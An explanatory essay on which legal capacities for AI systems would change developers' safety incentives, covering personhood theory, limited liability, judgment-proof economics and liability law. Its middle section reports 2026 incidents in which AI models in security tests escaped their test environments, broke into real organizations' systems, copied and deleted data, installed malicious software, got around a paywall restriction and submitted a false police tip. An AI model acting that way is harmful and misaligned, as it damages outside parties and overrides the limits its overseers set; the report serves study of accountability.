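# Which Legal Capacities for AI Systems Would Change Developers' Safety Incentives

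## Legal personhood as separate capacities, and how liability affects spending on safety

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or owe duties under a legal system. Human beings have it from birth, and companies, universities and states have it too. In practice it is a collection of separate abilities and burdens, which lawyers call incidents of personhood. For example, a legal person can own a house, sign a lease, sue a landlord, and lose its savings to a creditor who wins a judgment.

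Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not have this status today. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems counted as objects everywhere the law had ruled on the question. When a bank's software buys shares faster than any human could follow, the bank owns the shares and owes the price. Some scholars and legislators have proposed giving AI systems particular incidents of personhood, and others want to rule all of them out.

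Much of that argument concerns what an AI system might deserve. A different question is how each capacity would change the behaviour of developers, the companies that train AI systems and decide how to build and release them. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them. If the AI system were liable instead, the developer would have less reason to do so. If the law also protected the system from interference, it might be harder to inspect, correct or shut down the system. Other capacities could leave the developer's costs unchanged or increase them.

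### Personhood as a bundle

On the traditional view, an entity either is a legal person or is not. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) calls this the Orthodox View. In its simplest version, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a person, and everything else is a thing. According to Alexander and colleagues, most legal systems, including those of the United States, Europe and Canada, still use this two-way division.

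Visa Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki, thinks a single line between legal persons and everything else fits the historical record badly. In the American slave states before the Civil War, courts treated enslaved people as property for most purposes but still convicted them of crimes as persons. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a married woman's legal status merged into her husband's in many but not all respects. Infants have rights, but nobody holds them responsible for anything. Kurki's Bundle Theory instead treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate elements, which he calls incidents. Adults and companies have all or nearly all of them, and other entities can have a few.

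Kurki's theory does not draw a clear line between persons and non-persons. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, points out that Kurki names no minimum set of incidents that makes something a person, because he thinks the incidents fulfil their role in society only together. Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and gives clearer boundaries.

A legislature that wants to change developers' incentives need not settle this dispute. It needs only the power to grant one capacity without the rest, which lawmakers have used for centuries. A statute's wording can mislead, so it is more useful to ask who receives money under it and who pays. Virginia gives small delivery robots on its pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki doubts that this makes the robots right-holders, let alone persons, because the same statute refers to the rights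 of bicycles, and a driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner.

Companies, children and ships have very different sets of legal capacities. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and it is liable for its debts. Unlike a human being, it also has owners. An infant can inherit a house, and a representative can sue in the infant's name. Common-law countries often put the child's property in a trust, while many civil-law countries, such as Finland, make the child the owner and have a guardian manage the property. In either system, the infant cannot sign anything, and no court will hold it liable for harm.

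A ship is in nearly the reverse position. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how a court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against the ship itself, and order its sale to pay the judgment if the owners don't appear. Claimants then don't have to pursue a foreign owner hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would treat AI agents with no traceable owner the same way, with courts seizing an agent's operating funds or "arresting" its software.

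Alexander and colleagues deny that suits against ships turn the ships into persons. Such a suit, they argue, gives a court authority over the ship so that the court's ruling binds everyone with an interest in it, but it gives the ship no legal standing. That seems the better reading of the doctrine, but whether the ship counts as a person makes little difference to the owner's incentives, because an owner who ignores the suit loses the ship either way, and it can be sold to pay the claimant.

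### The incidents one by one

Kurki divides the incidents of legal personhood into passive ones, which an infant can hold because they require no capacity for sophisticated action, and active ones, which require some ability to act in the legal world.

| Type | Incident | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Fundamental protections | Others must respect the holder's life, liberty and bodily integrity |
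| Passive | Special rights | Others can owe the holder something in particular, such as payment under a contract |
| Passive | Ownership | The holder can have property |
| Passive | Freedom from ownership | Nobody can own the holder |
| Passive | Standing | Courts will hear claims in the holder's name |
| Passive | Victim status | The holder can count as the victim of a crime |
| Passive | Legal harm | An injury to the holder can call for compensation |
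| Active | Legal competence | The holder can change legal relations by its own acts, for example by signing a contract |
| Active | Onerous personhood | The holder answers for its own conduct in criminal law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and elsewhere |

Six capacities carry most of the weight in proposals about AI, and they do not match these rows one to one.

Owning means having assets in one's own name, which for an AI system could be a bank balance, computing hardware or the shares of a company. The capacity to contract can be passive or active. An infant has the passive capacity and can be a party to a contract that a guardian makes, while an adult also has the active capacity to decide which contracts to enter. An AI system that negotiated and signed contracts for itself would need the active capacity.

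Suing means bringing a claim in one's own name, and standing is a claimant's entitlement to have a court hear a particular complaint. A company can sue its customers over unpaid bills, for example, but has no standing to complain that somebody libelled its neighbour. Folková explains that standing in Kurki's sense has two aspects: the courts will enforce the holder's entitlement, and the holder may choose whether to enforce it. An infant has the first, and a guardian exercises the second on the infant's behalf.

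An entity owes duties if the law requires or forbids certain conduct by the entity itself. It has the capacity to be sued if it can be named as a defendant and have a judgment entered against its own assets. A lawmaker could impose duties on AI systems without attaching any penalty. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, calls these nominal duties and imagines a rule requiring programmers to build their systems to obey them.

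A few legal capacities depend on others. An AI system that has to compensate a victim needs something to pay with, so, as Kurki notes, the capacity to be sued in tort is of little use without the capacity to own property. An entity could, however, own property and remain immune from suit.

The capacity to be sued also raises the question of whom the law is trying to deter. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki describes an AI trader that weighs the profits of insider dealing against the likely fines, and argues that penalties could steer such a system even if it feels nothing, because a fine or a shutdown would interfere with its goals. That may be right, but in one version of the example the AI system pays the fines and compensation, and its designers are not liable. The penalty may then improve the trader's conduct while giving the designers no reason to build the next one more carefully.

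Fundamental protections and freedom from ownership affect oversight most directly. Kurki's chapter describes hypothetical humanoid robots that nobody may own and whose attempted shutdown counts as attempted homicide. An operator who suspected a fault in such a robot and tried to shut it down would face a criminal charge. None of the six capacities needs such protections to work. A company has all six and can still be sold or dissolved.

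### Limited liability is a further grant

Legal personhood and limited liability are separate, although modern business law usually provides both and people often think of limited liability as part of what a company is. Personhood gives a company its own assets and debts. Limited liability stops creditors from pursuing the owners for debts the company cannot pay, so the owners lose at most what they put in.

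Kurki illustrates the ordinary arrangement with Mary, a vet who forms a one-person company, Mary Inc., for her practice. She has two sets of rights and duties, one under each name. If Mary Inc. borrows money and fails, the lender can take the clinic's equipment but normally not Mary's house. Business Law Today, a publication of the American Bar Association, describes the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form, as liable for its own obligations, with nobody else vicariously liable for them. Vicarious liability is one person's liability for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a wrong committed by an employee.

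Legal personhood and limited liability have each existed without the other. Roman cities could own property and make contracts in their own names, and the English and Dutch East India Companies were founded in 1600 and 1602. Historians disagree about when shareholders gained limited liability. Some date it to those two companies, and others to the 1850s or even the 1930s. If the later dates are right, business corporations existed for centuries without it.

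Rome also had something like limited liability without personhood. A master could give an enslaved person, who was legally property, a fund to trade with, called the *peculium*. As Kurki's 2019 chapter explains, the master acquired whatever the enslaved person earned but was liable to creditors only up to the value of the fund.

So a legislature could make an AI system a legal person while leaving its developer fully liable for the system's debts, or cap the developer's losses without giving the system any rights. Kurki reports that some theorists describe limited liability as a privilege that the state grants to companies and that justifies imposing extra duties on them.

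Even where owners have this protection, it does not cover harm they cause through their own carelessness. Florida's statute, as published by the Florida Senate, frees members and managers from a company's debts when they would owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member or manager". A person who carelessly causes harm owes damages because of that carelessness. Another article in Business Law Today quotes the official commentary on the 2013 model LLC statute, which gives the example of a professional firm. A member who commits malpractice is liable like anybody else, but the other members do not have to pay what the firm owes.

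Nevada's Supreme Court applied the same principle to the managers of a water park, whom plaintiffs accused of running it negligently. According to JD Supra, the court noted that the state's LLC statutes do not protect members from liability for personal negligence. The rule is widespread, though not settled everywhere. In *16 Jade Street v. R. Design Construction* (2013), according to Justia's summary, South Carolina's Supreme Court declined to decide whether the state's LLC statute shields members from liability for their own wrongs, because the builder had committed none.

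Suppose a developer places an AI system in a separate company and that company becomes liable for an accident. Limited liability would protect the developer, as owner, from the company's unpaid debts. The developer would still be liable for its own negligence in training the system badly or releasing it without tests, but victims would have to prove that negligence, which may be hard.

They might instead ask a court to pierce the veil, which means making the owners pay the company's debts despite limited liability. A legislature could also pass a statute releasing the developer from liability for its own negligence. That release would be a third grant, separate from personhood and limited liability.

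### The judgment-proof problem

Damages deter carelessness only up to the amount the careless party can pay. A party is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. The standard analysis of how such parties behave is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It starts with the example of someone who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose no more than $30,000, so has no more reason to prevent the $100,000 accident than to prevent one that does $30,000 of harm.

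Shavell describes an electric company with $100m in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Because the company can lose at most $100m, it may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, spending one more dollar on care would reduce expected harm by one dollar.

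Under strict liability, an injurer owes damages for harm without any proof of carelessness. If the injurer is not risk-averse and has assets *y* smaller than *h*, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and so spends too little on care. Shavell proves that care rises with assets, and that the injurer takes no care below a certain level of assets.

The result is milder under negligence, where injurers are liable only if they are proved to have taken too little care. Taking proper care therefore frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Shavell shows that some injurers who would take too little care under strict liability take full care under negligence, even though they could not pay for the whole harm. The poorest injurers take too little care under both rules.

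That comparison depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which does not use up the injurer's money. MacMinn (2002) revisits the comparison with attention to this assumption in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. If care costs money, spending on precautions reduces what victims can collect. A firm that expects to lose everything in an accident is then partly spending its victims' money on safety, which makes care cheaper for it under strict liability than Shavell's version implies.

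An injurer might pay less than the harm it caused because it lacks the money, or because it escapes liability. Victims may never find out who hurt them, or may fail to prove it. Economists long used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably for both problems. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes keeping them separate. The distinction is useful for AI because a very rich developer can still escape liability if nobody can trace the harm to its system. The developer's spending on safety depends on its expected payment, which is the average amount it would pay from its own funds for one accident, after allowing for the chance of escaping liability.

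Shavell finds a flaw in each possible remedy. Vicarious liability and veil piercing make a richer party liable, but they reduce risk only to the degree that this party can control the injurer. A minimum-asset rule excludes the poorest injurers, including some who could have paid for the average harm they would cause. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and it does not make the injurer pay for the harm that remains. Criminal penalties can deter people with little money to lose, but they are expensive to impose.

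Compulsory insurance leads an injurer to take proper care if the insurer can observe the injurer's precautions and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe them, a fully insured injurer has no financial reason to take any. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, re-examined both kinds of requirement and again found that insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to take care, depending on what insurers observe.

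### A worked example

We can compare the legal capacities using invented figures. Suppose an AI system might cause an accident that does $1,000m of harm, and its developer can choose among three levels of care before release.

| Care | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | 4% | $40m | $40m |
| Medium | $10m | 2% | $20m | $30m |
| High | $18m | 1% | $10m | $28m |

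High care is best for society because it has the lowest total. A developer that expected to pay the full $1,000m after every accident would face the same totals, so it would also choose high care.

Now let the expected payment be some smaller amount, *L*. Low care costs the developer 0.04*L*, medium care costs $10m + 0.02*L*, and high care costs $18m + 0.01*L*. Moving from low to medium care costs $10m and saves 2% of *L*, so it pays once *L* is above $500m. Moving from medium to high costs another $8m and saves 1% of *L*, so it pays once *L* is above $800m.

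| Expected payment for one accident | Low care | Medium care | High care | Developer's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $16m | $18m | $22m | Low |
| $700m | $28m | $24m | $25m | Medium |
| $900m | $36m | $28m | $27m | High |

A developer's expected liability for a $1bn harm could be $400m for different reasons. It might have enough assets to pay in full but only a 40% chance of having to, or it might be certain to pay but have its liability capped by law at $400m. Its incentive to spend on safety is the same in both cases, but victims would receive either full compensation or nothing in the first case and $400m in the second.

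The effect of a change in the law therefore depends on the developer's expected payment before the change. Lowering that payment from $1,000m to $850m costs victims money, but the developer takes the same care as before. A reduction from $850m to $750m doubles the risk of an accident, from 1% to 2%.

The example also shows the other mistake Shavell describes, in which a risky activity goes ahead when it should not. With an expected payment of $300m, the developer takes low care and expects to lose $12m, so it will release any system that brings it more than $12m. Society's expected loss at that level of care is $40m. If a system is worth $25m to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer will release it, at an expected net loss of $15m to society as a whole.

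These thresholds assume that the expected payment is the same whatever care the developer took. If a negligence rule required high care and courts judged care without error, a developer that took high care would spend $18m and owe nothing. Low care would be cheaper only if the expected payment for a negligent developer were under $450m, and medium care would never be the cheapest choice. In practice, though, victims have to prove what went wrong in a developer's training and testing, which lowers the expected payment and weakens the incentive to take high care.

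The figures leave out reputation and regulation, both of which can raise care above the level in the table. A developer may fear losing customers or staff after an accident, even if no court makes it pay damages. Regulators may also require precautions regardless of what the developer expects to pay in damages.

The example also assumes that the developer could pay $1,000m in damages. But an AI accident might cause more harm than its developer could pay for, which would make the developer judgment-proof even if its AI systems had no legal capacities. If the developer has $600m in assets and no insurance, its expected payment cannot exceed $600m even if every victim wins, so the threat of damages can induce at most medium care.

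## What developers pay for now: the 2026 break-ins by AI models during tests

An AI system cannot be a defendant today, so what a developer can expect to pay depends on how well victims can use existing law against people and companies. That law is hard to apply to a series of accidents in 2026, in which AI models taking part in security tests broke into the computers of real organizations that nobody had asked them to attack.

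### The break-ins and the false tip

On 21 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, in one case as early as April.

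Each test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. Neither company knew this until July.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment. It added a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search had missed. The four break-ins took place over seven test runs.

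| Model | Harm to outsiders | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Break-ins at third parties | Broke in after it failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and user data copied, and records deleted | Carried on after recognizing that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software on 15 real systems, and a break-in at a security company | Kept treating the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real |
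| Internal research model | A break-in at one company | Stopped on recognizing that the target was real |

In the July report, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the September report, it had also found two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It still believed that none of the break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended.

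A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less serious events in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In one of these cases, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The model left the name and contact fields blank. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the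 tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The law treats a model as its developer's property, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission to intervene. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later reran the models from chosen points in those transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether they would behave differently. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation.

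### The lawsuits that followed

Advocacy groups filed two of the lawsuits that followed, and neither suit is a claim for compensation by an organization whose systems the models entered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September over the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST seeks court orders and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

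In November four other groups, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Philadelphia tip as one of several recent cases in which developers lost control of their models. It asks the court for an injunction, an order that the defendants do or stop doing something.

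Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants win injunctions and the return of money or property, but not damages. If a court ordered developers to stop testing models without better safeguards, the delay might still cost them more than compensating every victim so far. But an order that only forbids unauthorized access to other people's computers adds little to a developer's existing duties, apart from penalties for contempt of court if the developer violates it.

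LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. A victim that never sues weakens deterrence, because it lowers the developer's expected payment as much as one that sues and loses.

Anthropic takes the risk of liability seriously enough to warn investors about it. In the prospectus for its stock market debut, the company told them that customers and users might bring claims over the actions of rogue AI agents and that the legal framework was uncertain, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also had an open inquiry into Anthropic in late October, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026).

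Anthropic had already tightened its monitoring, set new requirements for outside testing firms and restricted some models' internet access before the November suit. Its reputation, its coming share sale and pressure from the White House may all have influenced these changes, along with the risk of damages.

### Negligence by the company running the test

Alexander and colleagues explain that when an object causes harm, the law looks for a person to hold responsible, such as its owner, manufacturer or user. Some scholars think highly autonomous AI systems create a "responsibility gap", because a system may do something that none of these people intended or could have predicted. The gap looks fairly narrow in the Anthropic cases, because one company was both developer and deployer. It trained the models, set their task and ran them.

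A victim would most naturally sue Anthropic for negligence. The victim would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and took too little care, and that this caused a loss the law compensates.

American courts often judge carelessness by weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it would remove. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. Shavell's model uses much the same comparison to find the best level of care.

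Anthropic's July report would help a claimant here because it lists steps that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs during them, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. None of these steps seems expensive compared with the harm from a break-in at an unrelated company.

Anthropic would not necessarily escape liability by arguing that other developers were making similar mistakes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

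Carelessness may therefore be the easiest thing to prove, but victims first have to find out about the break-in. By late July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations it then knew about, and neither had detected the break-in. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it might never have faced a claim from either.

Much of LASST's account of the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI's own technical report and a METR report published on the same day. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives evidence to the people who may sue it. Heavier liability could make developers more careful, but also less willing to look for accidents that nobody else has noticed. A legal duty to report such incidents, with penalties for concealment, would reduce that problem.

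A court might also divide the loss. Irregular's test environment had the open connection, so a jury could assign Irregular part of the fault. Some of the victims had weak passwords or left parts of their systems accessible without a login, and many American states reduce a claimant's damages for the claimant's own carelessness. Anthropic has written that it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, but that statement is about engineering culture and would not stop the company from arguing in court that others share the fault.

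The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. American courts usually award compensation in negligence for injury to people or damage to property, and they are reluctant to award it for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. A company whose data an AI model copied might have to pay investigators, change its passwords and reassure its customers, and a court could see all of that as purely financial loss. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted has a better argument that its property was damaged, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

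The Philadelphia police would have even less to claim, because the tip took up almost none of their time. Even if it had taken more, many American courts do not let a city bill a wrongdoer for ordinary police work. Giving the police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania only if the person knows it is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew that the model had sent a tip.

### Product liability and the deployer's share

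Product liability would spare victims some of this work. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes, even to bystanders. The advantage over negligence is smaller for design defects, because many courts ask whether a reasonable safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

Courts are still deciding whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. An overview of chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026) notes that the judge then refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early.

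More rulings are likely. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order that brought twelve cases against OpenAI before one court. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and harmed them or their relatives, for example by reinforcing delusions. They will probably struggle most to prove causation, since OpenAI can point to a user's earlier illness or own decisions. Alexander and colleagues read Character.AI's motion to dismiss in the *Garcia* case as similarly implying that the user was responsible.

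Product liability fits the test break-ins badly because Anthropic had not sold the systems that caused the harm. One was an internal research model, and another was an early version of a later product. All four ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to the models it releases. Product liability would fit much better if a customer's copy of Claude broke into a stranger's system during ordinary work.

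In that case the customer would be the deployer, and might have to pay too. Deployers have tried to escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

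When both developer and deployer are at fault, each may pay for only part of the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, who was using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and one third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129m in compensation was about $43m. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200m in punitive damages, so the company owed more than the full $129m.

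Developers can also use contracts to pass losses on to their customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes prospectus warnings that these protections are also uncertain. Even if these protections hold, they do not stop people outside the contract from suing the developer.

### Computer-misuse law and the missing intent

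If a human employee had broken into these companies, the companies' lawyers would probably have started with the laws against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss. California's equivalent lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. These statutes let victims recover much of the financial loss that they couldn't recover by suing for negligence.

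These laws are hard to apply because they require a particular state of mind. The federal law generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. LASST's claim under the Californian statute depends on showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission".

In the Anthropic cases, it is hard to say who intended to attack a real company. Opus 4.7's written reasoning identified its target as a real company, but the law does not treat a model as having knowledge or intent. Anthropic's staff can have both, but they thought the model was in a sealed simulation. If a human tester employed by Anthropic had written the same reasoning, a court could have attributed the tester's knowledge to Anthropic. Some scholars would extend a similar rule to AI systems, but courts do not currently apply one.

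Anthropic's finding that its models were reckless does not prove that the company was reckless in the legal sense. Legal recklessness usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so a claimant would need evidence about what the company's staff knew.

OpenAI's position may be weaker, because LASST alleges that the company already had signs of the danger from earlier incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized control of an internal tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the central accusation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were running amok. If LASST proves those dates, it will have good evidence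 of carelessness, but knowledge of earlier escapes does not by itself show that OpenAI knowingly entered a particular company's computers.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

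AB 316 stops a developer from arguing in court that its AI system's decision was a superseding cause, an independent event that breaks the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the victim's loss. Courts sometimes accept that argument when a third person commits an unexpected crime.

AB 316 does not create a new kind of claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability or blame other people or companies. So a developer barred from arguing that it owes nothing because the model acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. The two arguments will often rest on the same facts. If courts readily accept the second, the law may change few results.

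LASST relies on AB 316 to answer the objection that the agents, rather than OpenAI, did the hacking. That may work against the simplest form of the objection. But LASST has to prove knowledge as part of its own case, and removing a defence does not prove it.

LASST must also show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives this argument some support. In that case, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can sue under the Unfair Competition Law after spending staff time to counter an unlawful practice. It is less clear whether briefings about a break-in that did not involve LASST qualify.

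### The two European directives

The European Union has gone further for one group of victims with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble confirms that this includes AI systems. Manufacturers are strictly liable, so a victim need only prove a defect, damage and a causal link. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This statement serves a similar purpose to AB 316, though in European law a preamble only guides how the binding articles are interpreted.

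The directive also makes proof easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. This presumption could decide the case for someone injured by a system that even its developer does not fully understand.

Companies such as Hugging Face get none of these benefits, because only human beings can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A developer can also avoid liability if it never put the product on the market, as with a model used only in its own tests.

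In most cases, manufacturers also keep the defence that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An AI developer might well try it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misalignment as severe as it saw in the break-ins, and that such behaviour remains difficult to find in advance. But it had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, which would make it harder to argue that the problem was undiscoverable.

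A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies too. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European company that suffers a break-in like those of 2026 therefore has to rely on its own country's ordinary rules about fault.

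### The baseline in the worked example

We can combine these obstacles into a single figure, the chance that a developer has to pay for an accident its system causes. Suppose that chance is 60% for the $1,000m accident in the worked example. The developer's expected payment is then $600m, and medium care is its cheapest choice. Now suppose abolishing the autonomy defence raises the chance to 75% or 85%.

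| Chance of having to pay | Expected payment | Low care | Medium care | High care | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600m | $24m | $22m | $24m | Medium |
| 75% | $750m | $30m | $25m | $25.5m | Medium |
| 85% | $850m | $34m | $27m | $26.5m | High |

The developer moves to high care at 85%. At 75%, victims are more likely to be paid than before, but the developer takes no more care. These percentages are invented, and because AB 316 leaves the foreseeability argument open, the real improvement could be closer to the 75% case.

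In the worst cases, a developer could also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards. The November complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Abolishing a defence also helps only victims whose cases reach court. If victims can trace a $1,000m accident to the developer only 70% of the time, the developer's expected payment cannot exceed $700m even if they win every case, so it will still choose medium care. People would notice an accident that large more readily than a copied database, but they might not know whose AI system had caused it. For such accidents, a rule requiring developers to keep records and report incidents could improve safety more than AB 316.

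## Being sued: the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Anyone harmed by an AI system today has to work out which company to sue, and usually has to prove what that company did wrong. Victims could avoid much of this if they could sue the AI system itself and it had money to pay them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of this idea, which it called electronic personality.

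The effect on safety depends on whether the developer is still liable. An AI system is a replacing defendant if it is liable instead of its developer, who then owes the victims nothing, and an additional defendant if both are liable.

### The 2017 resolution

The European Parliament (2017) made the proposal in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, adopted on 16 February. The resolution had no legal force. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots and to study several ways of handling liability.

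Most of the options were ways to secure compensation. Producers or owners of certain robots would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a compensation fund would supplement it. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so that anybody dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits of its liability for property damage. Parliament left open whether all robots should share one fund, and whether contributors should pay a single fee or keep paying over the robot's lifetime.

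Parliament also suggested limited liability for any manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into the fund. Its last option was that "in the long run" at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Limited liability and electronic personality were therefore separate options, and only limited liability would have reduced what developers pay. The wording on electronic persons does not release the manufacturer from liability. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament wrote that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human, not a robot, and that a robot's trainer should bear more of it the longer the training had lasted. Parliament also opposed restricting victims' damages merely because a non-human had caused the harm, except in cases of property damage.

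### How the proposal failed

According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she warned that the Commission's first strategy on AI and robotics, which it was then drafting, could include legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts signed the letter. According to Euronews (2018), they called the new status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

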